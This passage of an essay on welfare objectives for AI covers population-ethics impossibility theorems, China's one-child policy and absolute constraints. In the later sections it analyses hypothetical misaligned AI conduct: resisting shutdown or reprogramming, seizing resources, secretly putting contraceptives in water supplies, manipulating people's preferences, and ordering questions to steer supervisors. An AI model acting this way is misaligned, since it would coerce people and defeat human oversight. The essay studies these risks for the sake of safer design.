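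If the rule prefers (3, 8) instead, then by the same reasoning it must always favour the better-off position. It can't treat the two outcomes as equally good. If it did, replacing 4 and 6 with 3.5 and 5 would make (3.5, 5) exactly as good as (3, 8), and so as good as (4, 6), although everyone is better off in (4, 6). The proof for larger populations is more complicated, but one position still determines the ranking.

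So no other rule that meets these conditions can correct the median's high ranking of Q by ruling out trades of a large loss for a small gain. If only welfare levels are comparable, the claim that the worst-off people lost more than the middle person gained is meaningless. Anyone who objects to Q for this reason is assuming that gains and losses can also be compared between people.

A different objection to Q is that the people who lose were already the worst off. This objection only requires comparing levels, but it supports leximin instead of the median. Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, considers changes in which one person gains, another loses and everyone else is unaffected. He argues that such a change can be an improvement only if the gain is larger than the loss, or if the person who gains starts out worse off than the other person ends up. If gains aren't comparable,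 only the second justification is available. Suppose the person at 2 in P falls to 0 so that the middle person can rise from 6 to 6.1. The median goes up, but the change can't be justified this way, because the person who gains started at 6 and the person who loses ends at 0. Raschka's condition leads to leximin when combined with the principle that a gain to anyone is an improvement if nobody loses, and with some assumptions about the range of possible outcomes.

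Like rank-weighted rules, the median violates separability. Suppose a decision raises Ann's welfare from 3 to 4, lowers Bob's from 8 to 6, and leaves Carl's unchanged. The median rises from 3 to 4 if Carl's welfare is 0, but falls from 8 to 6 if it is 10.

### Ways around the theorem

Nebel argues in *Ethics without numbers* (2023) that someone can compare only welfare levels and still reject the condition about replacing numbers, because changing the numbers on a scale is different from changing how well people's lives go. If the best-off person's welfare really were much higher, a rule could rank the outcomes differently without comparing gains.

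One of Nebel's examples is a rule that ranks an outcome higher the more people it has above some fixed level of welfare, and uses leximin to break ties. The rule requires only comparisons of welfare levels, just as a rock collector can select rocks above a certain hardness without knowing how much harder one rock is than another.

With the level at 5, P and Q each have three people above it, R has one and E has none. P beats Q because P's worst-off person is better off. With the level at 3, E wins because all five people are above it, and at 6.05, Q wins. Nebel's rule therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it can still victimise people. With the level at 5, a planner following the rule would take everything from any number of people at 4 to raise one person from 4.9 to 5.1.

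Another way to escape is to allow some comparisons of gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers present a result for a planner who can compare welfare levels and people's gains and losses between outcomes, but not the gaps between people within a single outcome. If a rule ignores people's names and treats any gain as an improvement when nobody loses, it must prefer the outcome with the larger sum of welfare over some fixed set of positions. That set could be the middle position alone, all the positions, which gives total welfare, or the middle three. Summing the middle three gives P 15, E 13.5, Q 13.1 and R 0. This rule considers the person at the bottom only to break ties, but it rejects the move from P to Q because the second person's loss of two units outweighs the middle person's gain of a tenth of a unit.

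### Median income as a statistic

These objections don't apply to reporting median income as a statistic. A commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended in 2009 that governments pay more attention to how income, consumption and wealth are distributed. It thought the median was a better guide than the mean to how the typical household is doing, but also wanted information about the top and bottom of the distribution.

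If we treat the numbers in P and Q as incomes, moving from P to Q raises the median by 0.1, but the mean falls from 5 to 4.42 and the lowest income falls from 1 to 0. Someone who saw all three figures would probably not call this an improvement. In a move from P to R, the mean would rise from 5 to 8, and the fall in the median would be the warning sign. The median is useful here because it can move in the opposite direction from the other figures, but an AI system that maximised the median alone would ignore these conflicts.

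Median income needs careful interpretation even as a statistic, because it can rise when poorer people die or move away, without anyone's income going up.

### Would a floor help?

A designer could tell a system to maximise the median only among outcomes in which nobody falls below some minimum level of welfare. A minimum of 1 excludes Q and R, and the system would choose P, with a median of 6, over E, with a median of 4.5. A minimum of 2 leaves only E. If the minimum is above 4.5, none of the four outcomes qualifies, so the designer would need another rule for choosing among them, such as leximin.

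The floor limits how far people can fall, but the welfare of people between the floor and the median still doesn't count. With a floor of 1, the system would prefer (1, 1, 6.1, 7, 9) to P, halving the second person's welfare to raise the middle person's by 0.1. If it could divide 25 units freely, it would leave two people at 1 and give the other three about 7.67 each.

A floor doesn't solve the problems with changing populations either. Adding ten people at 1.5 to P would lower the median from 6 to 1.5, even though all ten would be above a floor of 1. If the floor applies only to people who are still alive, the system could meet it by killing anyone below it. To rule this out, the designer would have to count everyone who ever lives or separately prohibit killing.

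A median with a floor is still much better than the median alone, and if Nebel is right, it doesn't require comparing gains. But if a designer can compare gains even roughly, I think a prioritarian rule is better. For example, a rule that adds up the square roots of people's welfare ranks P above Q and R without needing a floor. It also rejects the change to (1, 1, 6.1, 7, 9), because that scores 10.12 and P scores 10.51.

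## Proofs that no population objective meets every requirement

Every rule for populations in the last two sections has some implication that most people would reject. Parfit hoped someone would find a rule with no such implication, which he called Theory X. Philosophers and economists have since proved a series of theorems, each showing that no rule can meet all the requirements on some short list, even though each requirement looks reasonable by itself. The best-known theorems come from the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius.

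### Four requirements

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, proves that no ranking of populations satisfies these four conditions:

- Quality: there is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high level of welfare, that is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare, however many of them there are.
- Inequality Aversion: take any number of people at a high level of welfare, and any two lower levels. If enough other people are at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle one.
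- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone who already exists gains, and new people with lives worth living join them, the result is not worse.

Quality rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The other three requirements are weaker than they may seem. Inequality Aversion does not specify how many people have to gain, so someone who cares a great deal about the best off can still accept it. Dominance Addition requires only that new lives don't outweigh a benefit to everybody else, not that they make the world better.

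The contradiction involves four populations. They resemble the ones in Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, with slightly different numbers.

| Population | Welfare |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 people at 90 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 91, plus 99,000 others at 1 |
| Y | The same 100,000 people as in A+, all at 2 |
| Z | The same 100,000 people, all at 3 |

Suppose that A is good enough to be the excellent population in Quality, that 3 still counts as very low, and that 99,000 people are enough for Inequality Aversion. (Someone who thinks it would take billions can use the same argument with larger numbers.)

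1. By Quality, A is at least as good as Z.
2. By Egalitarian Dominance, Z is better than Y, because everyone has 3 instead of 2. So A is better than Y.
3. By Inequality Aversion, Y is at least as good as A+, because 99,000 people rise from 1 to 2 while 1,000 fall from 91 to 2. So A is better than A+.
4. By Dominance Addition, A+ is not worse than A. This contradicts step 3.

The second step of Huemer's argument compares total welfare, whereas Arrhenius only needs to put welfare levels in order and say which lives are worth living. His proof also covers rankings that leave some populations uncompared. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shortens the proof to three lines.

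### Which requirement each rule violates

Any rule that ranks all four populations has to violate at least one of the conditions. The table gives the scores under four rules.

| Rule | A | A+ | Y | Z | Condition violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 90,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | Quality |
| Mean | 90 | 1.9 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 5 | 85,000 | −310,000 | −300,000 | −200,000 | Dominance Addition |
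| Geometrism | 9,090 | 9,191 | 202 | 303 | Inequality Aversion |

The sum of square roots violates Quality, like the total. The median and maximin violate Dominance Addition, like the mean.

The philosopher Theodore Sider constructed a rule called Geometrism in 1991, only to show that a rule could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ever counting an extra worthwhile life as a loss. Geometrism lists people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each person slightly less weight than the one before. If the first weight is 1 and each later weight is the previous one divided by 1.01, the weights add up to at most 101, so a population at welfare level 2 can never score more than 202, however large it is. But the rule favours the best off. In an example from Greaves, moving 40 units of welfare from someone at 100 to someone at 20 leaves both at 60, which is a worse outcome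 under the rule.

Egalitarian Dominance is the hardest of the four requirements to give up, though some person-affecting views violate it. For example, if a planner could also choose to create nobody, a view that counts only people who will exist whatever the planner chooses would treat Y and Z as equally good.

### Can we drop one?

Anyone who rejects Dominance Addition still has to give up something else, because Arrhenius has another theorem that doesn't use that condition. A defender of the mean may not see much wrong with rejecting it, because if adding people with poor lives is bad, it could sometimes be bad enough to outweigh a gain of one unit each for the people already there. Arrhenius's other theorem replaces Dominance Addition with a condition that rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. It also extends Quality to cover additions to an existing population, and requires that enough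 big gains can make up for one person's small loss.

A person who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives avoids all of these impossibility results because, as Greaves points out, total welfare satisfies every other condition in the theorems.

Some related conclusions are harder to accept, though. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any excellent population and any number of terrible lives, a population of those terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better. Ranking populations by total welfare implies this too. With 1,000 people at −90 and 181,000 at 1, total welfare is 91,000, more than A's 90,000. Thomas derives this conclusion from Egalitarian Dominance, Dominance Addition and two conditions about trading a small loss to one person for larger gains to many others.

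In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement about how much weight the conclusion deserves. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that its other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agree that there is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles.

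The signatories have different reasons for this. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, or think the huge population could never exist. They add that Parfit later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seem implausible.

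If the signatories are right, Quality isn't a requirement and the contradiction disappears, since the total satisfies the other three conditions. But the statement explicitly does not endorse the total or any other rule, and it doesn't say that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. For a designer who needs an objective, the total is still only a candidate.

### Eckersley's argument against strict objectives

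Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that results like these count against giving a high-stakes AI system an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Because such a function scores every outcome, it ranks every pair and must violate at least one of the conditions. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessments for criminal defendants, and systems that allocate doctors' time, which can affect how long people live, how well they live and whether they have children. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the disputed conclusions while there is so little agreement about which to accept.

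Mixing the total and the mean doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a designer adds total welfare to 1,000 times the mean, so that the two count equally for A, which scores 180,000. A million people at 1 score 1,001,000, of which 1,000,000 comes from the total. As Eckersley notes, a weighting that seems sensible for today's population can stop working once technology allows a much larger one.

Another idea is to learn the objective from people's choices. Eckersley replies that the theorems still apply to any complete ranking the system learns, and that the conflict is already present in supervisors' choices between pairs of outcomes.

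Suppose supervisors always prefer A to Z, Z to Y, Y to A+, and A+ to A. The usual training method gives each outcome a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores, but no set of scores can match all four preferences. If every pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives all four outcomes the same score. The system is then indifferent between 100,000 people at 3 and the same people at 2. If three pairs have 100 labels each and the fourth has 10, the best fit reverses the supervisors' preference on that pair. Which moral principle the system violates would then depend on how much data the developers happened to collect on each question.

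### Why one gap is not enough

Eckersley proposes letting the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering. Being unranked is different from being equally good. If A and Z were equally good, a tiny gain for everyone in Z would make Z better than A, but if they are unranked, they may stay unranked after the gain. Eckersley thinks this fits a supervisor who is torn between two aims, whereas current training methods treat a refusal to choose as indifference or as no information.

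A designer might hope to keep three of the four conditions and leave only the hardest comparison, A against Z, unranked. Eckersley proves that this cannot work. Write *x* ≤ *y* for "*y* is at least as good as *x*", and suppose the conditions require

*w*₁ ≤ *w*₂ ≤ … ≤ *wₙ*, and also *wₙ* ≤ *w*₁,

where at least one of these outcomes must be strictly better than the one before it. That makes the circle impossible. Now suppose a system leaves only the last comparison open and accepts the rest. By transitivity, *w*₁ ≤ *wₙ*. The system has therefore ranked *w*₁ and *wₙ* after all, contrary to what we supposed. Since we can start numbering at any point in the circle, no comparison can be the only open one, and at least two must be.

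In the example, Z is better than Y, which is at least as good as A+, which is at least as good as A. A system that accepts all three rankings has to rank Z above A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. But a system that leaves A unranked against the other three can still consistently rank Z above Y and Y above A+.

In this proof, Dominance Addition requires A+ to be at least as good as A. Arrhenius's version requires only that A+ is not worse than A, which is also true if the two are unranked. Under his version, the system with these gaps violates only Quality, because Quality requires A to be at least as good as Z.

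Eckersley also considers a system that is unsure which complete ranking is correct and assigns a probability to each. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation sum to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a circle of *n* conditions, at least one probability of violation is 1/*n* or more.

### Critical ranges

The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had already proposed a rule that leaves some pairs of different-sized populations unranked. It replaces the single critical level with a range. When two populations differ in size, one is better only if it has the higher score at every critical level in the range. When they are the same size, the one with more total welfare is better.

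When the critical level ranges from 0 to 5, A scores lower than Z at 0 (90,000 against 300,000) and higher at 5 (85,000 against −200,000), so the two are unranked. A is also unranked against A+ and Y. A+, Y and Z have the same population size, so they are ranked by total welfare, with Z first and A+ last.

The range has to be wide enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If it stops at 2, Z scores higher than A at every level in the range, so the conclusion follows again.

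Arrhenius objects that these gaps are in the wrong places, because most people think A is clearly better than Z. A wide range of critical levels also creates worse gaps. Suppose one population has 1,000 people at −90 and another has 100,000 people at 4. At a critical level of 0, the second scores far higher, but at 5 it scores −100,000 and the first scores −95,000. The view therefore doesn't rank 100,000 worthwhile lives above 1,000 lives of torment.

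He also asks what would explain the gaps, since the populations here differ only in size and welfare, and the critical-range view assumes that welfare is fully measurable. Gaps would make sense if a ranking had to weigh welfare against something else, such as liberty, with no common measure.

This is a strong objection to the view as an account of which populations are better, but a weaker one to using the view in a machine, where a gap can mean that the designers don't want the system to decide. They would still need to add a rule for cases like the torment one, where nearly everyone agrees on the answer.

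### What a system does with unranked options

A system with a partial ordering still has to decide what to do when its best options are unranked. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, searching for a clearly better one and asking a human. He thinks none of them is ideal.

Doing nothing also affects who is born. A hospital system that stops allocating fertility treatment because it cannot rank the possible populations has in effect chosen the smaller one.

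A system that chooses freely among unranked options can end up with a plan worse than the one it started with. Suppose it is planning for people who don't exist yet and its current plan is Z. It may switch to A, since the two are unranked, and later switch from A to Y for the same reason. It has then replaced Z with Y, which has the same people but leaves all of them worse off. A designer could forbid the system to choose anything worse than a plan it has already given up. The system would then need to remember its past options, and two systems facing the same choice could act differently because of their histories.

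Searching for a better option works if one is available. On the critical-range view, a plan that gives 100,000 people a welfare of 90 is better than A, A+, Y and Z, but there may not be enough resources to carry it out.

### How often would this happen?

In practice, a system might rarely need to choose between unranked options. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) argue that rival theories can recommend the same policy, such as investing in the education and status of young women in developing countries. They assume that this would improve the women's lives, that some would choose to have fewer children, and that slower climate change would later allow more good lives than the lower birth rate prevents. Total and mean welfare would then rise, and the worst-off lives might improve too.

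Such agreement depends on the facts and on the available options. Arrhenius and colleagues point out that a politician who has to compromise may need to know how much worse a 95% cut in emissions is than a 100% cut, and theories that agree on the best policy can disagree about that. Agreement can also fail when animals are counted, because environmental changes may affect the number of wild animals much more than how well each one lives. Maximizing total welfare and maximizing mean welfare could then favor very different policies.

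They also suggest applying the conditions only to populations that could actually exist. A rule could then rank populations by total welfare up to some enormous size and level off beyond it, which would satisfy several of the usual conditions within the limit and still avoid the unlimited Repugnant Conclusion. But this may not help much, because one of their possible limits is 10⁵⁸ lives, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated people a superintelligence could create. If an excellent life is 100 times as good as one barely worth living, ranking by total welfare can still place 10⁵⁸ lives barely worth living above almost 10⁵⁶ excellent ones.

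The argument from agreement is most convincing for an adviser comparing a few ordinary policies. It is weaker for a powerful optimiser, which can also choose options that enormously change the size of the population.

### Who breaks the ties

Asking people to choose between unranked options gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions, even though it seems the safest response. Take a supervisor with the four preferences above, starting from A. If the system offers A+, then Y, then Z, the supervisor accepts every change and ends up with Z. If it offers Z straight away, the supervisor keeps A. A system that chose the order of its questions could get either result without lying. Showing the supervisor all four options together would prevent this, but the supervisor would then have to give up one of the preferences, which is the choice the designers wanted to avoid.

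Gaps in the ranking could still make a system safer if it responds to them by pausing and keeping its options open. People would then have time to argue about the decision, and those who made it would be accountable for it. If the developer instead programs a default, such as choosing at random or carrying on as before, the developer has made the decision in advance, and users may never notice.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the second may be wrong. More resources would help a system bring about either A or Z, so a system that cannot rank the two may still have a reason to take control of resources from people.

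Uncertainty about population size also doesn't restrain a system when the number of people is fixed. In the earlier example with five people, a system using the critical-range view would still move from P to R, where one person has everything, and would have no question to raise first.

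## How a welfare objective can recommend coercion over births and lives

A system that ranks every possible population has no gaps to ask people about. It can work out which population scores best and then try to bring it about. The argument that this leads to coercion has four premises:

1. The system ranks outcomes only by a welfare objective, and it does whatever leads to the outcome it ranks highest.
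2. Its actions can change how many people exist.
3. It has the power to change this even when people object.
4. Consent and rights have no weight of their own in its decisions. They matter only through their effects on welfare.

If all four are true, the system will impose the best-scoring population, unless people would have chosen that population anyway. This holds even if the system isn't hostile and understands what welfare is. The form of coercion depends on the objective, since one may call for preventing births and another for forcing them.

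### Three objectives for a machine in charge

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine an AI that does every economically valuable job better than people can and has taken over the most important decisions. Most of their scenarios involve machines whose goals don't match human welfare. But they also consider a machine that does maximise human welfare, and point out that nobody knows which formula it should use. They compare three:

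- The Benthamite objective adds up everyone's utility, so the number of people counts.
- The Millian objective takes the average utility of the people alive at each moment and ignores how many there are.
- The Rawlsian objective takes the utility of whoever consumes least.

Each objective sums these scores over time, giving less weight to later years and to years that humanity may not survive to see.

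Growiec and Prettner expect the Benthamite machine to bring about the Repugnant Conclusion. The Millian machine would keep the population small, by anything from "birth control policies to outright killing". Killing can raise the average welfare it maximizes because that average leaves out the dead. The Rawlsian machine would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount.

All three belong to a family of objectives with two parameters. Written per head, the score at each moment is

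*N*^ν × *u*(*m*), where *m* = (Σ *cᵢ*^μ / *N*)^(1/μ).

Here *N* is the number of people, *cᵢ* is person *i*'s consumption and *u* turns consumption into utility. ν sets how much population size matters, and μ sets how much inequality matters. If μ is 1, *m* is mean consumption. As μ falls, *m* moves towards the lowest consumption in the population. The Benthamite objective has μ = 1 and ν = 1, the Millian has μ = 1 and ν = 0, and the Rawlsian has ν = 0 with μ approaching −∞.

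Dividing by *N* inside the bracket modifies the printed formula, which adds up consumption without dividing. Without the division, the Millian score depends only on total consumption, so a machine with a fixed amount to distribute would have no reason to keep the population small. Dividing by *N* creates that reason, because fewer people means more for each.

In both versions, the Millian machine ignores how consumption is spread only because the formula applies *u* to pooled consumption. It is more usual to apply *u* to each person's consumption and then average the results. If *u* rises more slowly as consumption grows, a machine maximising that average would share consumption equally, so the contrast with the Rawlsian machine comes partly from the paper's choice of formula.

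Setting ν between 0 and 1 is a compromise between the two extremes, but any ν above zero still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. A lower ν only raises the number of people required. Suppose *u* is linear, so that utility rises in proportion to consumption, and ν is 0.5. Then 1,000 people at 90 score √1,000 × 90, or about 2,846, and any population at 1 scores the square root of its size. The population at 1 scores higher once it exceeds 8.1 million people, compared with 90,000 under the plain total.

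It also still gives a reason to prevent births. With ν = 0.5, adding one person to a large population raises the score only if their welfare is more than about half the mean. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 90, adding a child who would have a good life at 40 lowers the score.

### One economy, three population policies

The population the machine would aim for depends on what it can produce. In the automated economy that Growiec and Prettner describe, output depends on machines rather than human work, so an extra person takes a share of output without adding to it. A ruler therefore loses an ordinary reason to keep people alive, their usefulness.

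Suppose output is fixed at 10,000 units a year and everyone gets an equal share. Let *u*(*c*) = 1 − 1/*c*, the curve the paper later uses for high risk aversion. Someone with 1 unit then has a utility of zero, and nobody can have a utility above 1.

| ν | Best-scoring population | Consumption each | Utility each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Millian) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | 3 | 0.67 |
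| 1 (Benthamite) | 5,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

If 4,000 people are alive when the machine takes over, it would increase the population by 1,000 under the Benthamite version, reduce it by 667 under the middle version, and leave one survivor under the Millian version. It would also leave one survivor under the Rawlsian version, because equal shares are larger when fewer people take them.

The Benthamite result here is less bleak than the paper predicts, since everyone has half the highest possible utility. Lives barely worth living maximize total welfare only if very good lives take vastly more resources than modest ones, so that the machine produces more welfare by giving a little to many people. But the result still requires people to have 1,000 extra children, whom they may not want.

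Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a machine devoted to human well-being will have parameters that some people disagree with, and that bad outcomes for many people are plausible. The table supports this conclusion, because changing one number switches the recommended policy from forced births to killing.

### Testing the premises

The first premise combines a way of ranking outcomes with a willingness to do whatever ranks highest, and a designer can accept the ranking without that willingness.

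The second premise is easy to satisfy, because a system that allocates housing, jobs or medical care already affects how many children people have. A designer who tried to take population out of the objective by counting only people who already exist would still give the system a reason to prevent births. In the automated economy, each new child uses resources that existing people could have consumed, and the child's own welfare would no longer count in its favour. The objective would therefore recommend preventing any birth that didn't please the parents and others enough to make up for the lost consumption. A system told to keep the population constant would also have to override people's own choices, because those choices change the number of people.

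The third premise is a forecast about who will hold power. Growiec and Prettner think people will hand over decisions to AI because anyone who keeps slower human decision-makers involved will be at a competitive disadvantage. They also expect an AI in charge to prevent people from switching it off or reprogramming it, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. They don't predict how likely a takeover is, but their illustrative scenarios use chances from 1% to 100% once such an AI exists.

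One objection to the fourth premise is that freedom may be part of welfare. On some objective-list theories, having control over your own life makes it go better, so a secret sterilisation harms you even if you never find out. This gives consent limited weight. If losing that control lowers a couple's welfare by 10 units, a gain of 11 units elsewhere is enough to justify sterilising them.

An AI system can lead to coercion without power of its own if a government carries out its recommendations. China's one-child policy is the closest human precedent, with a mathematical model, a numerical target and a state willing to enforce that target.

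### Song Jian's projections

Song Jian, a leading Chinese missile scientist, was an expert in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. In the late 1970s he began working on population. Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, a group known for its 1972 warnings about the limits to growth.

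An engineer guiding a missile chooses a target, predicts where each control setting will lead, and adjusts the controls. In Song's version, the target was population size and the control was the number of children each woman had. According to Greenhalgh, quoted by Marketplace (2010), Song used the same formulas with different inputs, and so "treated people like missiles".

Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that China, which then had about a billion people, was on track for 4.26 billion by 2080 (Taipei Times, 2026). Song's group thought the best population for that date was 700 million or less. To reach that target, fertility would have to fall quickly to one child per couple, stay there for 20 to 40 years, and then gradually return to about 2.1, the number that keeps a population stable.

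The government also had a nearer target. In 1979, a group of top scientists announced that China had to stay within 1.2 billion people to meet its economic goals for 2000 (White 2016, *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*). The main goal was a gross national product of $1,000 per person, which the government later reduced to $800. Product per person is a mean, so preventing births raises it as long as output doesn't fall in proportion. The goal has the same structure as the Millian objective, but it measures production instead of welfare.

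The model had serious faults even as a forecast. China had no reliable population data at the time, and the projections took no account of what families wanted. Many rural families needed children to work the land and support them in old age, and a daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, argued in key meetings that these families found having only one child unthinkable, but Song's side won.

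### How China enforced the limit

In September 1980 the leadership announced the policy in an open letter to Communist Party members. Couples needed a state permit to have a child. Officials required women of childbearing age to have regular gynaecological examinations, and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Urban couples who complied got benefits such as free health care and priority for school places, while those who didn't could lose their jobs and housing. In the countryside, officials sometimes destroyed homes or detained a pregnant woman's parents until she gave in.

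*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) gives official figures of 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations for 1983, the worst year. White reports that many of the women sterilised had already finished having children and were using contraception reliably. Sterilising them prevented few births, if any, but local officials had quotas to meet. The policy had replaced welfare with income per person, then income with births, and then births with operations, so officials could meet their targets without reducing births.

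### What historians dispute

Historians disagree about how much Song's work mattered. Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child*, argues that a handful of aerospace engineers hijacked the policymaking process. Others reply that party leaders were considering a one-child limit by 1978, before Song's projections, and that his group gave them a scientific-sounding justification for something they already wanted. *Missile Science, Population Science* claims that Song persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only one. This could be true even if they were already sympathetic.

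Coercion in China also began before the model. During the 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", officials enforced late marriage, long gaps between births and a limit of two or three children. Some monitored women's menstrual cycles to detect pregnancies. The model probably helped to justify a stricter limit. If the critics are right, a better model might not have prevented the policy, because leaders could have looked for another that supported it.

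The policy's effect is also disputed. Chinese officials credit it with preventing 400 million births. But *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy* reports that the fertility rate, roughly the number of children per woman, had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. The rate then fluctuated for most of the 1980s, despite the mass sterilisations.

The figure of 400 million is based on a government study that extended the slow decline in birth rates between 1950 and 1970 into later decades. The study projected 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, but the actual rate was 15.6. *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017) describes how three demographers checked this projection against 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births per 1,000 people, so much of the decline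 credited to the policy would probably have happened anyway.

The demographer Daniel Goodkind estimates that all birth planning since 1970 left China's population between 360 million and 520 million smaller than it would otherwise have been. His projections assume that without the one-child policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.0 births per woman in a single year, as couples married earlier and had the births they had postponed. His critics calculate that his projections require a jump to 4.6, which they call absurd.

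*Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) constructed a "synthetic China" to estimate what would have happened under other policies. It found that the 1970s restrictions played a critical role and the one-child policy a much smaller one. *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* objects that the study switches to a different comparison in 1979, one that starts from the low fertility the earlier restrictions had produced. This leaves the gap between China and similar countries after that date unexplained. Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that nobody can separate the effects of the policy from those of social change.

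The one-child limit itself seems to have achieved little beyond what milder rules would have, though the total effect of birth planning remains uncertain. China's East Asian neighbours also reached very low fertility, through economic growth and voluntary programmes.

The last step of Song's plan, a return to about two children, has not happened. China moved to a two-child limit in 2015 and a three-child limit in 2021, and has tried paying people to have babies. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that none of this has raised fertility significantly. A planner that treats births as a control may be able to lower them but not raise them again.

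### Fear and resistance

A utilitarian can reply that coercion makes people miserable and provokes resistance. Both reduce welfare, so a system that predicts them should usually avoid coercion.

China's experience gives this reply some support. White describes villagers who hid until their babies were born, bribed or attacked officials, and in some cases killed newborn daughters so they could try again for a son. In 1984 the leadership, worried about losing authority in the countryside, let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Many local officials quietly sided with their neighbours and reported false numbers.

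But the limits on coercion depended on who had power. Enforcement weakened in the mid-1980s, when market reforms took away much of village officials' control over people's livelihoods. It became strict again after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Forced abortion was no less terrible for the women involved, but the state had become more willing and able to overcome resistance.

An AI system might be able to prevent resistance altogether by acting in secret. Suppose the best-scoring population would add 1,000 units of welfare, but imposing it by force would remove 1,500 through fear, grief and fighting. The system then has no reason to use force. If it could secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply, the only certain loss might be the sadness of couples who believe they are infertile, say 200 units. A 10% chance that people find out and react as badly as they would to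 open force adds an expected loss of 150. The total expected loss is 350 units, far less than the 1,000 gained, so the system would choose the secret programme.

The system might also persuade people to want the number of children that best serves its objective. They would then have nothing to resist, and if welfare means getting what you want, they might lose no welfare. The reply that coercion lowers welfare by causing fear and resistance is therefore strongest when the system is weak or clumsy.

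### Forbidding some means

Another reply is Greaves's point that a theory can rank outcomes and still include side constraints. But the system in the argument does whatever scores best, so side constraints protect people only if a designer builds them in.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes that AI systems should never take certain actions, such as killing people, however much value those actions would produce. One reason is that we should distrust a system whose objective favours them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would really want an AI to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that its objective is faulty in a way that favours killing them. If we learn that the objective does favour it, the objective is 10,000 times as likely to be faulty as to reflect what we really want. The same reasoning applies to a system that recommends mass sterilisation,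 especially since every population objective has implications that most people reject.

A designer could instead try to change the ranking by training the system to believe that what it would gain by coercion isn't valuable. Barrington considers a similar fix for a system that might replace humans with beings that get more welfare from the same resources. The designer trains it to believe that humans are always more valuable, but a capable system may discover that this is false. If it keeps the belief anyway, it may draw strange conclusions, such as that human DNA is what matters, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have human DNA. A constraint avoids this problem because the system can believe that an outcome would be better and still not bring it about.

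Unlike the reply from fear, a constraint doesn't depend on anyone's ability to resist. It forbids both the secret contraceptive and the open campaign, provided the designer has described the forbidden actions well enough. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Similarly, a system forbidden to sterilise people without consent might make family housing unaffordable.

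The range of methods China has used to limit births shows how hard it is to separate incentives from coercion. Many people see free health care for small families as an ordinary incentive, and detaining someone's parents is plainly coercion, but fines and dismissals fall somewhere in between. A rule against influencing births at all wouldn't work, because almost every large policy influences them. The designer therefore has to list forbidden means, and a strong optimiser will search for means that aren't on the list.

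A further constraint could protect against omissions from the list. Barrington suggests giving the system a duty not to interfere with its off switch and to comply when someone uses it, even if it would prefer to keep running. This challenges the premise about power, since people could stop a population policy they hadn't thought to forbid. But they would have to notice the policy first, so the off-switch duty works best alongside a duty not to deceive them.

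### What absolute constraints cost under risk

Almost anything a system does on a large scale has some chance of killing someone. A constraint that forbids only actions that are certain to kill permits a 99% risk of death, while one that forbids any risk rules out ordinary activities such as driving to the supermarket.

Under a rule Barrington proposes, the system first calculates how seriously it should expect each action to violate its duties, for instance by the expected number of people killed. It rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of some number *n*. Then it chooses the action with the smallest rounded figure and breaks ties by expected value. If *n* is 0.1, an expected 0.01 killings rounds to zero, so the system can choose that action if it has the highest expected value among those that round to zero. Because the rule rounds the expected number instead of ignoring small probabilities,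 a tiny risk of killing a billion people still counts for more than the same risk of killing one.

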